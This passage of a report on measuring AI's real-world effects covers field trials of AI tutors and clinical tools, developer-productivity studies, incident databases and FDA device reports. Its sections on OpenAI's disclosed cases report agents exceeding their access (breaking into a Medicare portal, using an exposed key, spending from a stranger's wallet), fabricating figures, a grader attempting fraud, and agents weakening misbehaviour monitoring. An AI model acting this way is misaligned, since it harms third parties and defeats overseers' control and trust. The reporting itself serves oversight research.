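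Sharing of this kind is continuous and goes in several directions, whereas incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after the event. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting and warns against rules that accidentally make sharing information trigger a duty to report. A company that feared this might wait for its lawyers to approve a warning, and the attackers could move to another service in the meantime. Customer confidentiality also limits what companies can pass on, because the most useful evidence is often the suspect's conversations. A wrong accusation could spread too. If one company banned a virologist by mistake, several others might do the same.

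Deployers outside the Forum depend on what its members choose to publish. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many who commented on a US request for information about agent security wanted government to make sharing easier. For the clinic, the most useful information would often be local, such as a notice that another clinic with the same vendor had received a letter with hidden instructions. The notice would have to come from the vendor, which may learn of the letter only if the other clinic reports it.

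## Field studies and experiments on people who use AI

Service logs, conversation records and outcome records show what happened while people used an AI system. The system's impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second directly. If urgent patients at a clinic see a doctor 20 minutes sooner than last year, its AI triage assistant may be the reason, or the clinic may have hired another nurse. Field studies follow people who use a system in their real setting, and the comparison researchers choose determines which effects they can attribute to the AI.

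### Four ways to choose a comparison

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system. The clinic could send half its patients to the assistant and half to a nurse. Apart from that, the two groups would differ only by chance, and a statistician can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

Nurses who see the assistant's questions may start asking them of all patients, including those in the control group, which would make the measured difference between the groups smaller. Researchers therefore often randomise whole clinics, classes or teams. People in the same group resemble each other, so each adds less information. With m people per group and a correlation ρ between them, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 48 clinics take part with 30 patients each and ρ is 0.15, the 1,440 patients provide as much information as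 about 270 patients randomised individually.

Many people who are offered a system never use it. Comparing people by what they were offered, which statisticians call intention to treat, measures the effect of the offer. Dividing that effect by the share of people who used the system when offered it gives the average effect on users. If the offer shortens patients' average wait by three minutes and 30 per cent of them use the system, those users waited ten minutes less on average. This calculation is correct only if nobody in the comparison group used the system and the offer changed nothing for people who ignored it.

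In a staggered roll-out, sites get the system on different dates, ideally in random order, and sites that don't have it yet serve as the comparison. This suits organisations that want everyone to have the system eventually, but a careless analysis can reverse the result. Suppose the North clinic adopts an AI assistant in January and the South clinic in July. Waits at North are four minutes shorter than before in the first half of the year and ten minutes shorter in the second, as nurses learn to use the assistant. Waits at South fall by four minutes after July. An analyst who uses North as the comparison for South would set South's four-minute fall against North's further six-minute fall and conclude that the assistant lengthened waits by two minutes, when it shortened them at both clinics.

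A before-and-after comparison needs only one site, but its estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Adding a site that did not adopt the system helps correct for this. If waits fall from 60 to 40 minutes at the clinic and from 60 to 50 at a neighbouring clinic without the assistant, the estimated effect is 10 minutes instead of 20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both sites would have followed the same trend without the AI.

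Researchers can watch people at work or interview them. They might find that nurses look at an AI assistant's recommendation only after making up their own minds, which would explain why a trial found no effect.

| Design | Comparison | What it can attribute to the AI | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Groups that chance did and did not select | The average effect of offering the system at those sites | Low use, spillover between groups, too few groups |
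| Staggered roll-out | Sites still waiting | The effect, if the sites would otherwise have changed alike | Effects that grow with time |
| Before-and-after | The same site earlier | Little, unless nothing else changed | Seasons, staffing, a new mix of patients |
| Observation at work | Often none | No effect size, but possible reasons for one | People who behave differently when watched |

### Three trials of AI tutors

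Schools and universities have run many of the largest experiments, partly because they already test their students. Three randomized trials from 2026 reached very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms spent two of their four weekly lessons with Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. These classes scored 0.258 standard deviations (SD) higher than the rest on a test written and marked by an outside firm, which would move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain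 only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.027 to 0.488. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers planned for 81 classrooms, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.203 SD. With 48 classrooms and the same assumptions, an effect would have to be about 0.26 SD to have the same chance of detection. A trial of that size usually misses smaller effects and tends to overestimate those it detects.

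*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Pupils in randomly chosen grades used Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of pupils in the other grades. Studies of Khan Academy without the AI tutor suggest similar gains for the same practice time.

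The Tennessee study also shows how bias can enter a trial after sound randomisation. Pupils leave remedial classes when they catch up. If the tutor works, more of its users leave, and those who remain are the ones it helped least. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept every pupil in the analysis after they left. This dilutes the measured effect, and they estimate that a full year of active participation had an effect of 0.14 SD. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers that figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a fair estimate for a pupil who stays all year, but a district deciding whether to buy the programme needs the smaller estimate that includes pupils who left, because some of its own pupils will leave too.

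In an experiment with 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, Jing Liu and colleagues randomly chose some to receive a study assistant for their courses. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructors had chosen. Within the same course, sections with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than sections without it. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *AI la facultate*, that was 4.12 points out of 100 among 1,353 students. Across the whole sample of 2,379, grades were 2.88 points lower with the assistant, a difference that was not statistically significant.

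| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Aged 13 or over, in 12 schools | Behind in maths, in 18 schools | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Who decided when to use the tutor | The teacher | The pupil, during compulsory practice | The student |
| Actual use | About 15 hours per class | Median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | 15% ever opened it |
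| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other maths software | Usual courses, with public chatbots available |
| Outcome | Purpose-made test, half of it on topics from the trial period | The district's standard test | Final grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD within the same courses |

### Why the tutor trials disagree

The gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee could be due entirely to chance, because the Sierra Leone interval includes 0.08. If the gap is real, the amount of use is a likely cause. In Tennessee, 96 per cent of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In Sierra Leone, the teacher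 scheduled the conversation, and pupils seldom tried to get direct answers.

The test may also matter. Half of the Sierra Leone questions covered what the classes had just studied, and a short course usually raises scores on such questions more than on a broad standard test. The pupils differed too. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD, while stronger pupils gained more. The Tennessee pupils were all in remedial classes, and Oreopoulos and Low found no significant difference in gains between the weaker and stronger ones, though their trial could rule out only large differences.

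Estimates of how much pupils gain from more hours of AI use also depend on assumptions. Google reports that pupils gained 0.380 SD from completing 12 hours with Gemini, but also that they gained 0.016 SD per hour, which comes to 0.19 SD over 12 hours. The first figure relies on the assumption that pupils who did fewer than 12 hours gained nothing, and the second on the assumption that every hour helped equally. It is not possible to tell from the data which is closer, because the researchers randomised access and not the number of hours.

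Students' use of the assistant does not easily explain the Maryland result. Only 15 per cent opened it, and around 40 per cent of those used it only once. If they accounted for the whole drop, they would have lost an average of about 28 points out of 100. Either most of the effect reached students some other way, or part of it was chance. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable, so students turned to other chatbots. The study also found less activity on the course website and suggests that students went to office hours less often. These findings fit the provost's explanation, but the trial did not record what students asked ChatGPT.

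Final grades are a weak outcome measure here because instructors set them knowing whether their class had the assistant. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also shift the average. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used uncurved scores, mostly from supervised pen-and-paper exams. Its instructors designed their own uses of AI, and the trial compared each class with its past results and with classes that had no such design. Scores rose by 0.32 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors probably use a tool better when they build it into their teaching than when they receive it ready-made, but the two trials don't prove this because their exams also differed.

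None of the three tutor trials isolates the effect of the AI. Google's classes also got tablets, a lesson structure, pair work and a field worker who charged the devices. The Tennessee programme added a chatbot but also replaced other software with a different set of exercises. Measuring the AI's effect requires a comparison group that uses the same software without the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. The most encouraging results on a later test came when the AI was part of exercises that pupils had to master before moving on, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

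An AI tutor can teach well when students complete the sessions, but they may use it much less than their schools expect. In the *StudentBench* trial (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. In two US school districts, however, pupils used one AI tutor for only about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Their schools expected two half-hour sessions a week.

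### What people believe about their own speed

Asking users whether AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial, but a 2025 experiment by METR showed that the answers can be very misleading. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude models of the time. Because tasks were randomised instead of people, each programmer served as their own comparison, which allowed such a small group to produce a result.

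Expert programmers working on large, familiar projects expected early-2025 AI tools to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed the tools had saved 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with an interval from about 2 to 39 per cent. The slowdown may not hold for other programmers or projects, or for later tools, which are far more capable. The gap between belief and measurement is the more lasting lesson, and it weakens any estimate built on perceived savings, such as the ten minutes per query that Stanford's hospital assumed for its record assistant.

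METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. In a February 2026 post, it reported that returning participants finished about 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. It considered the data unreliable because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI.

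This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. If a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three but doesn't affect the other seven, the true saving is 15 per cent. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its experiment could no longer measure by how much. It began changing the design.

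### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

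The result is more useful than a test of accuracy because the researchers measured what clinicians did after receiving the advice and followed how the clinics got staff to use the tool. Penda had to fit the tool into the normal visit and actively encourage staff to respond to its warnings, so another clinic that only installed the software might see a smaller benefit.

However, the doctors judged errors from written notes, which the tool also reads. A warning that the notes omit a patient's temperature may lead the clinician to measure it, or only to write down a figure they already knew, which improves the record but not the care. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups, but such differences are hard to detect because most patients in primary care recover anyway. If 4 per cent of patients still feel ill after a week, a study needs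 roughly 23,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 3.5 per cent, and more if it randomises clinicians.

### Skills without the AI

An AI system can improve people's work while weakening their ability to do it alone. A trial that compares people with and without the tool during the same month will miss that loss, because it appears only when regular users go back to working without the tool.

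Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors at four Polish centres became less skilled after they began using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancer. The centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

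A fall of six percentage points matters because patients with missed adenomas are more likely to develop cancer, but the fall may have causes other than lost skill. The study compared detection before and after AI was introduced, with no comparison centre that went without it. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the rate before AI was introduced. Such tools usually raise detection, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

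A stronger study would randomly assign whole centres to start using AI or wait, and test the doctors' unaided performance in both groups. The clinic can run a simpler check by having its nurses judge 20 cases a month without seeing the assistant's recommendation. Their accuracy on those cases will show whether they could still manage during an outage.

### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST tried to connect field testing to laboratory methods in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which it announced in 2024. The programme tests an application in three ways. Model testing checks whether the application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, testers try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as ordinary users would.

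The pilot, ARIA 0.1, gave a small set of submitted chat applications three tasks: discussing television programmes without revealing the plot, planning meals for people with particular needs, and giving accurate travel information. Annotators labelled the conversations, and testers answered questions about their experience. NIST combined these into an index of how robust an application was in context. The index is arranged as a tree, so a reader can trace a score back to the labels and answers behind it.

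Combining the methods can expose problems that one method would miss. For example, a tester may rate a meal plan as helpful while an annotator notices that it contains nuts the tester had asked to avoid. The pilot mainly showed that NIST could run all three kinds of test on the same applications and produce such scores. It did not establish how the applications affect people's lives. The field level was more a realistic usability test than a trial, because the testers carried out short set tasks through a test interface, nobody depended on the answers, and there was no comparison group without the application.

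### Why field methods are immature

Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies. Researchers have long known how to run randomised trials, but applying them to AI is harder because people disagree about what to measure, and both the systems and their users change quickly.

The studies above measured test scores, grades, working time, errors in notes and adenomas found. Even the three tutor trials shared no outcome, so nobody can simply average their results. A review cited by Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues found that more than 760 papers evaluating language models in health focused too much on accuracy and too little on safety and practical usefulness. Good causal studies are also scarce. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review that found only 52 among the 1,686 papers in its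 database on AI in education. The review also found that results varied with how people used the tools.

Attendees told NIST that they had waited months for permission to run studies with people. Google started its Sierra Leone trial four weeks after the ethics committee approved it, but it had the education ministry's backing, help from a local charity and a field worker in every school. Even so, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) did not announce the results until six months after the lessons ended.

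An AI system has usually changed by the time a field trial ends. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into its trial and let the pupils use the new model, as any school would, so the result is an average over two models. In January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically. Oreopoulos and Low checked the messages and found no change in how often pupils used it. If researchers freeze the model instead, the result applies to a single version, but that version may no longer be on sale. A practical compromise is to let the model change and use the version numbers in the logs to compare the periods.

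As AI use spreads, it becomes harder to find a comparison group that doesn't use it. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial with 193 teachers in Turkey in which pupils became somewhat less motivated when their teachers had a custom AI assistant. Teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI tool, so the trial compared that assistant with whatever teachers chose for themselves. METR could forbid AI use, but could not find enough programmers willing to go without it.

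A field experiment can compare two versions of an AI system. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a Taiwanese trial in which nearly 800 pupils used the same AI tutor for programming, but only half got problems matched to their progress. Those pupils did better on the final exam. A developer can act on that result immediately, but it does not show whether either group learned more than it would have without AI.

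Results also transfer poorly between sites. The Stanford review warns against generalising from its 52 studies because only ten took place in US schools. A significant average benefit does not mean that every site benefits. If the true effect of a tutor averages 0.1 SD but varies between schools with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31 per cent of schools would be better off without it. Estimating that variation takes many trials with the same outcome measure, and large studies in one place cannot replace them. Google is running the same kind of trial in several countries, which should help, although it is testing its own product.

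Until such series exist, a clinic has to treat Penda's results as a reason to run its own comparison. It could introduce its assistant site by site, in random order, and choose one outcome beforehand, such as how long patients with true emergencies wait for a doctor. With only a handful of sites, the clinic could detect a large effect at best, and it would have to record waiting times before the first site started using the assistant.

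## Incident reports and databases

Incident reports come from people who noticed that something had gone wrong. A patient complains, a newspaper prints a story, or a manufacturer notifies a regulator. Because researchers who run a trial choose beforehand what to measure, these reports are often the first evidence of a kind of failure that nobody was looking for.

### Databases built from the news

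Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public archive, and its editors decide what to include. In the database, a report is a source document, usually a news article, and an incident is a numbered entry for the event itself, so ten articles about one robotaxi crash make one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to be a specific event with alleged harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editors do not investigate whether an allegation is true, which is why many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

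Near harm has a narrow meaning. It covers a case where a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, because someone outside the system prevented the loss. It usually does not cover a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue", the database's term for a hazard that has not yet led to an event. If the clinic's triage assistant sent a patient with appendicitis home and he needed emergency surgery, the case would qualify for the database, but only once someone had made it public.

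The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. By the end of July 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1,618. Its editors added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The largest groups among these were scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), invented quotations and other errors in legal and formal records (19), and robotaxis and other physical machines (18).

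Atherton warns that these groups don't measure how often harm occurs. He had noticed stories about AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The batch also includes a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023. Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the figures for past years keep changing as editors add older events.

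The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor in which software reads and classifies news articles. It labels events that have already caused harm "incidents" and those that could plausibly do so "hazards". When students in Vietnam suffered distress over fake sensitive images, the monitor labelled the event an incident. It labelled a story about attacks on AI web browsers a hazard because the article reported no harm (OECD, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*, 2025). Software can process far more articles than a few editors can, but it also writes the summaries and the reasons for each label, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views.

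The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes the reports easier to analyse, but the tracker has the same gaps as the database because it does not collect its own cases.

All three depend on what journalists choose to cover and which languages the collectors read. Journalists will cover a fake video of a president but rarely a wrong answer about a benefit claim. The AI Incident Database publishes figures on reporting delays, the outlets it draws on and its most active submitters, so researchers can examine some of these biases.

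### What US medical device reports contain

Medical devices have a reporting system that does not depend on the press. US rules require manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain harmful events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Clinicians and patients may also send reports, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains.

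*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 incident reports from 2010 to 2023. Manufacturers and others classified 857 of the events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both deaths, the family said the device was not involved.

Two products account for 63 per cent of the reports. A system that identifies microbes in patients' samples has 319, and a blood glucose monitor has 275. The other 820 or so devices have only 349 reports between them, so more than half of them cannot have had any. In Babic and colleagues' own breakdown, the four product types with the most reports have 776, or 82 per cent. This contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent.

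The two products with the most reports may not be the worst ones. Babic and colleagues point out that their manufacturers may be more careful about reporting, and that the database does not record how often a device is used. A device without reports may be safe, rarely used, or making mistakes that nobody has recognised.

The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32 per cent give no date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general. Most reports about the microbe system concern wrong identifications, which can be life-threatening, but the records rarely show whether a patient was harmed. Manufacturers who asked for more details sometimes got no answer.

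The forms are also poorly suited to AI. A tool that has gradually become less accurate for older patients may not have malfunctioned in any single case, and the FDA's categories don't readily accommodate input drift or bias. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports using a standard list of 27 device problems that puts conventional programs and AI systems in the same category.

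### OpenAI's published agent cases

Developers have begun to publish incidents too, partly because outsiders found some first. In early September 2026, researchers showed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

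On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment incidents, together with six new cases. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), an incident qualifies even if it harmed nobody and is not part of a pattern, and it may come from any stage between development and public use. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The company set no deadline for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify someone outside the company.

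Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's list of incidents had grown to 19 by 16 October. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. Forlini dates the earliest to January, but *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express dates one of the first six to October 2025. In one of the most serious cases, a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical.

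The table lists some of the published cases and the Medicare breach, which was missing from the first six reports. Several discovery dates come from Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

| What happened (2026) | Occurred | OpenAI found it | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it had failed to find | – | 25 May | 16 September |
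| An agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | To the agency on 10 September, to the public on 24 September |
| A model paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| A research model added unrelated instructions to its own summaries | – | 9 August | 16 September |
| A model used as an automatic grader tried to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

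The grader case became public within ten days, much faster than the others. But one case is too few to show that the new process works, and quick disclosure is easier when no outsider is involved.

### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and messages released in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence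 that the agent had accessed patients' records.

*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the government's own systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it only when reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded the case by 12 August, 54 days after the event. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

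Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach, but the interval was 83 days in Australian time. Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew of the breach, so a rule requiring companies to report promptly after discovery would have shortened it by at most about four weeks. Notifying the agency any sooner would also have required monitoring the agent while it worked.

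Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion. The government now plans to make breach notices mandatory.

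In October, OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026).

Developers' disclosures are hard to compare because a company that publishes more looks worse. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 24 cases that a language model found by searching public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The absence of other developers may reflect how much they publish rather than how their agents behave.

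### Why counts are not rates

The number of reported incidents depends on how often people use a system, how often it causes harm, and what share of that harm somebody reports. A count alone cannot separate the three. If the clinic reports three patients in a year whom its assistant wrongly told to stay at home, and a large hospital with the same assistant reports nine, the hospital may use the assistant more, see harm from it more often, or report more of the harm.

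| | Clinic | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 3 | 9 |
| Conversations in the year | 73,000 | 730,000 |
| Reported cases per 100,000 conversations | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Share of cases that staff report | 50% | 10% |
| True cases per 100,000 conversations | 8.2 | 12.3 |

The hospital has three times as many reported incidents as the other site, but a third as many per use. After adjusting for the share of incidents each site reports, the hospital's estimated incident rate is the higher of the two. Public databases usually lack both the number of uses and the share of incidents reported.

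Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be reported than others. A robotaxi crash happens in the street, with witnesses and often police. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, the evidence is in a private conversation that relatives may never see. The latest AI Incident Database batch has 148 incidents, including 18 about machines in the physical world and 11 about dangerous conversations with chatbots, but these counts do not show which technology does more harm.

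A rise in reported incidents does not necessarily mean that AI has become more dangerous. If use of AI doubles in a year and journalists pick up 15 per cent of incidents instead of 10, the number of reported incidents triples even though the risk per use is unchanged. OpenAI says its published cases do not show how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI knows how many runs it reviewed, so it could publish rates for some kinds of behaviour, as it already has for disallowed content in ChatGPT.

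### Estimating how many incidents the databases miss

Researchers can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed by checking how much the databases overlap. They can compare two AI companies' lists of misuse groups in the same way. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of a fish population. They mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

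Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 appear in both. The estimated total is

N = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

Together the two databases hold 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different incidents, so they would have missed 680 of the estimated 1,000. The small overlap makes the estimate imprecise, with a standard error of about 150.

As with the companies' lists, the estimate is reliable only if the two databases collect independently, and databases that read the same news do not. Suppose there are 100 prominent incidents, of which each database records half, and 3,000 obscure ones, of which the first records 5 per cent and the second about 3.3 per cent:

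| | First database | Second database | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prominent incidents | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 3,000 obscure incidents | 150 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 30 |

The totals are the same as before, but the true number of incidents is 3,100, not 1,000. Prominent stories get into both databases and inflate the overlap. The calculation also leaves out incidents that never reach the press, so the true total is higher still.

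The estimate will instead be too high if the two databases specialise, say in different languages, because they then overlap less than independent ones would. It will also be too high if analysts fail to recognise the same event under two titles. If they found 30 matches but missed 10, the correct estimate would be 750. The editors of the AI Incident Database sometimes keep an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for its parts, so analysts must first decide what counts as one event. Comparing the database with MIT's tracker would be pointless because all the tracker's cases come from the database.

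### Harms spread over many people

Some harms are too small for any one person to report. The AI Incident Database's May–July batch includes an entry on software that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. If such a tool added one cent a litre, a driver who bought 50 litres a week would lose 50 cents a week and probably not notice, but a million such drivers would lose $26 million a year. Lawyers or regulators usually find this kind of harm by comparing prices across many stations.

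A hiring tool that lowers older applicants' chance of an interview from 10 to 9 per cent works the same way. It would deny an interview to 2,000 of every 200,000 older applicants, but no applicant could tell whether they were one of the 2,000. Simon Mylius, who developed the MIT tracker, told TIME that privacy problems, misinformation and the erosion of rights are less obvious in a single incident but add up to significant harm.

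More reports would not solve this problem, because the evidence comes from comparing groups. An auditor could find the hiring tool's effect by submitting matched applications that differ only in age. When Epic's sepsis model missed a case, no alarm sounded, so nurses had nothing to report. Researchers found the missed cases by comparing the model's scores with patients' records.

### What aviation and drug safety can teach

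Turri (2026) pointed to aviation as a model in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, presented at NIST's May 2026 workshop. The industry collects and investigates reports that cover a flight from loading to disembarkation, and staff can report confidentially. Turri suggested a mandatory federal repository for AI, with an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Such a channel might have revealed the wiki episode earlier, if anyone inside OpenAI had recognised it.

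Incidents are easier to track in aviation than in AI. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation has clear definitions, while scholars still disagree about what artificial intelligence is. Airlines also know how many flights they operate, so investigators can calculate accidents per million departures. For AI, the unit could be a conversation, a tool call or a day of an agent's work, and each would give a very different rate. A crash is also hard to overlook, whereas neither the agent's developer nor the agency it had entered noticed the Medicare breach for weeks.

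When drug regulators do not know how many people take a drug, they compare the share of its reports that mention a particular problem with the share for other drugs. This method can also be used for AI systems. Suppose 30 of 200 reports about one AI medical scribe (15 per cent) mention a wrong dose, compared with 3 per cent of reports about other scribes. The share is five times as high, which is a reason to investigate.

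The ratio can mislead too. A scribe that made twice as many errors of every kind would have a normal mix of reports. A newspaper story about wrong doses could prompt more users to report them. The method also assumes that all 200 reports concern the same product. A tablet has the same ingredients in every pack, but a vendor may change a scribe's model several times a year.

Turri also proposed linking incident reports to government registries of AI systems. Investigators could use a registry entry to find out what a system was for and who was responsible for it. To calculate an incident rate, they would still need to know how often people used the system, and only the developer's and deployer's logs contain that.

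## Surveys of how organisations monitor

Researchers can ask organisations whether they keep usable logs and whether anyone acts on them. Some have collected accounts of what people find hard about monitoring, and others have counted how many hospitals, device makers and software teams carry out a particular check.

### How NIST gathered its evidence

NIST's AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the broadest account of the difficulties of monitoring. In April 2025 they drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models, with a prompt that suggested about six categories, and used the answers to revise the draft. The final scheme has six categories. The prompt may have influenced that number, and other researchers could reasonably divide the field into four or nine.

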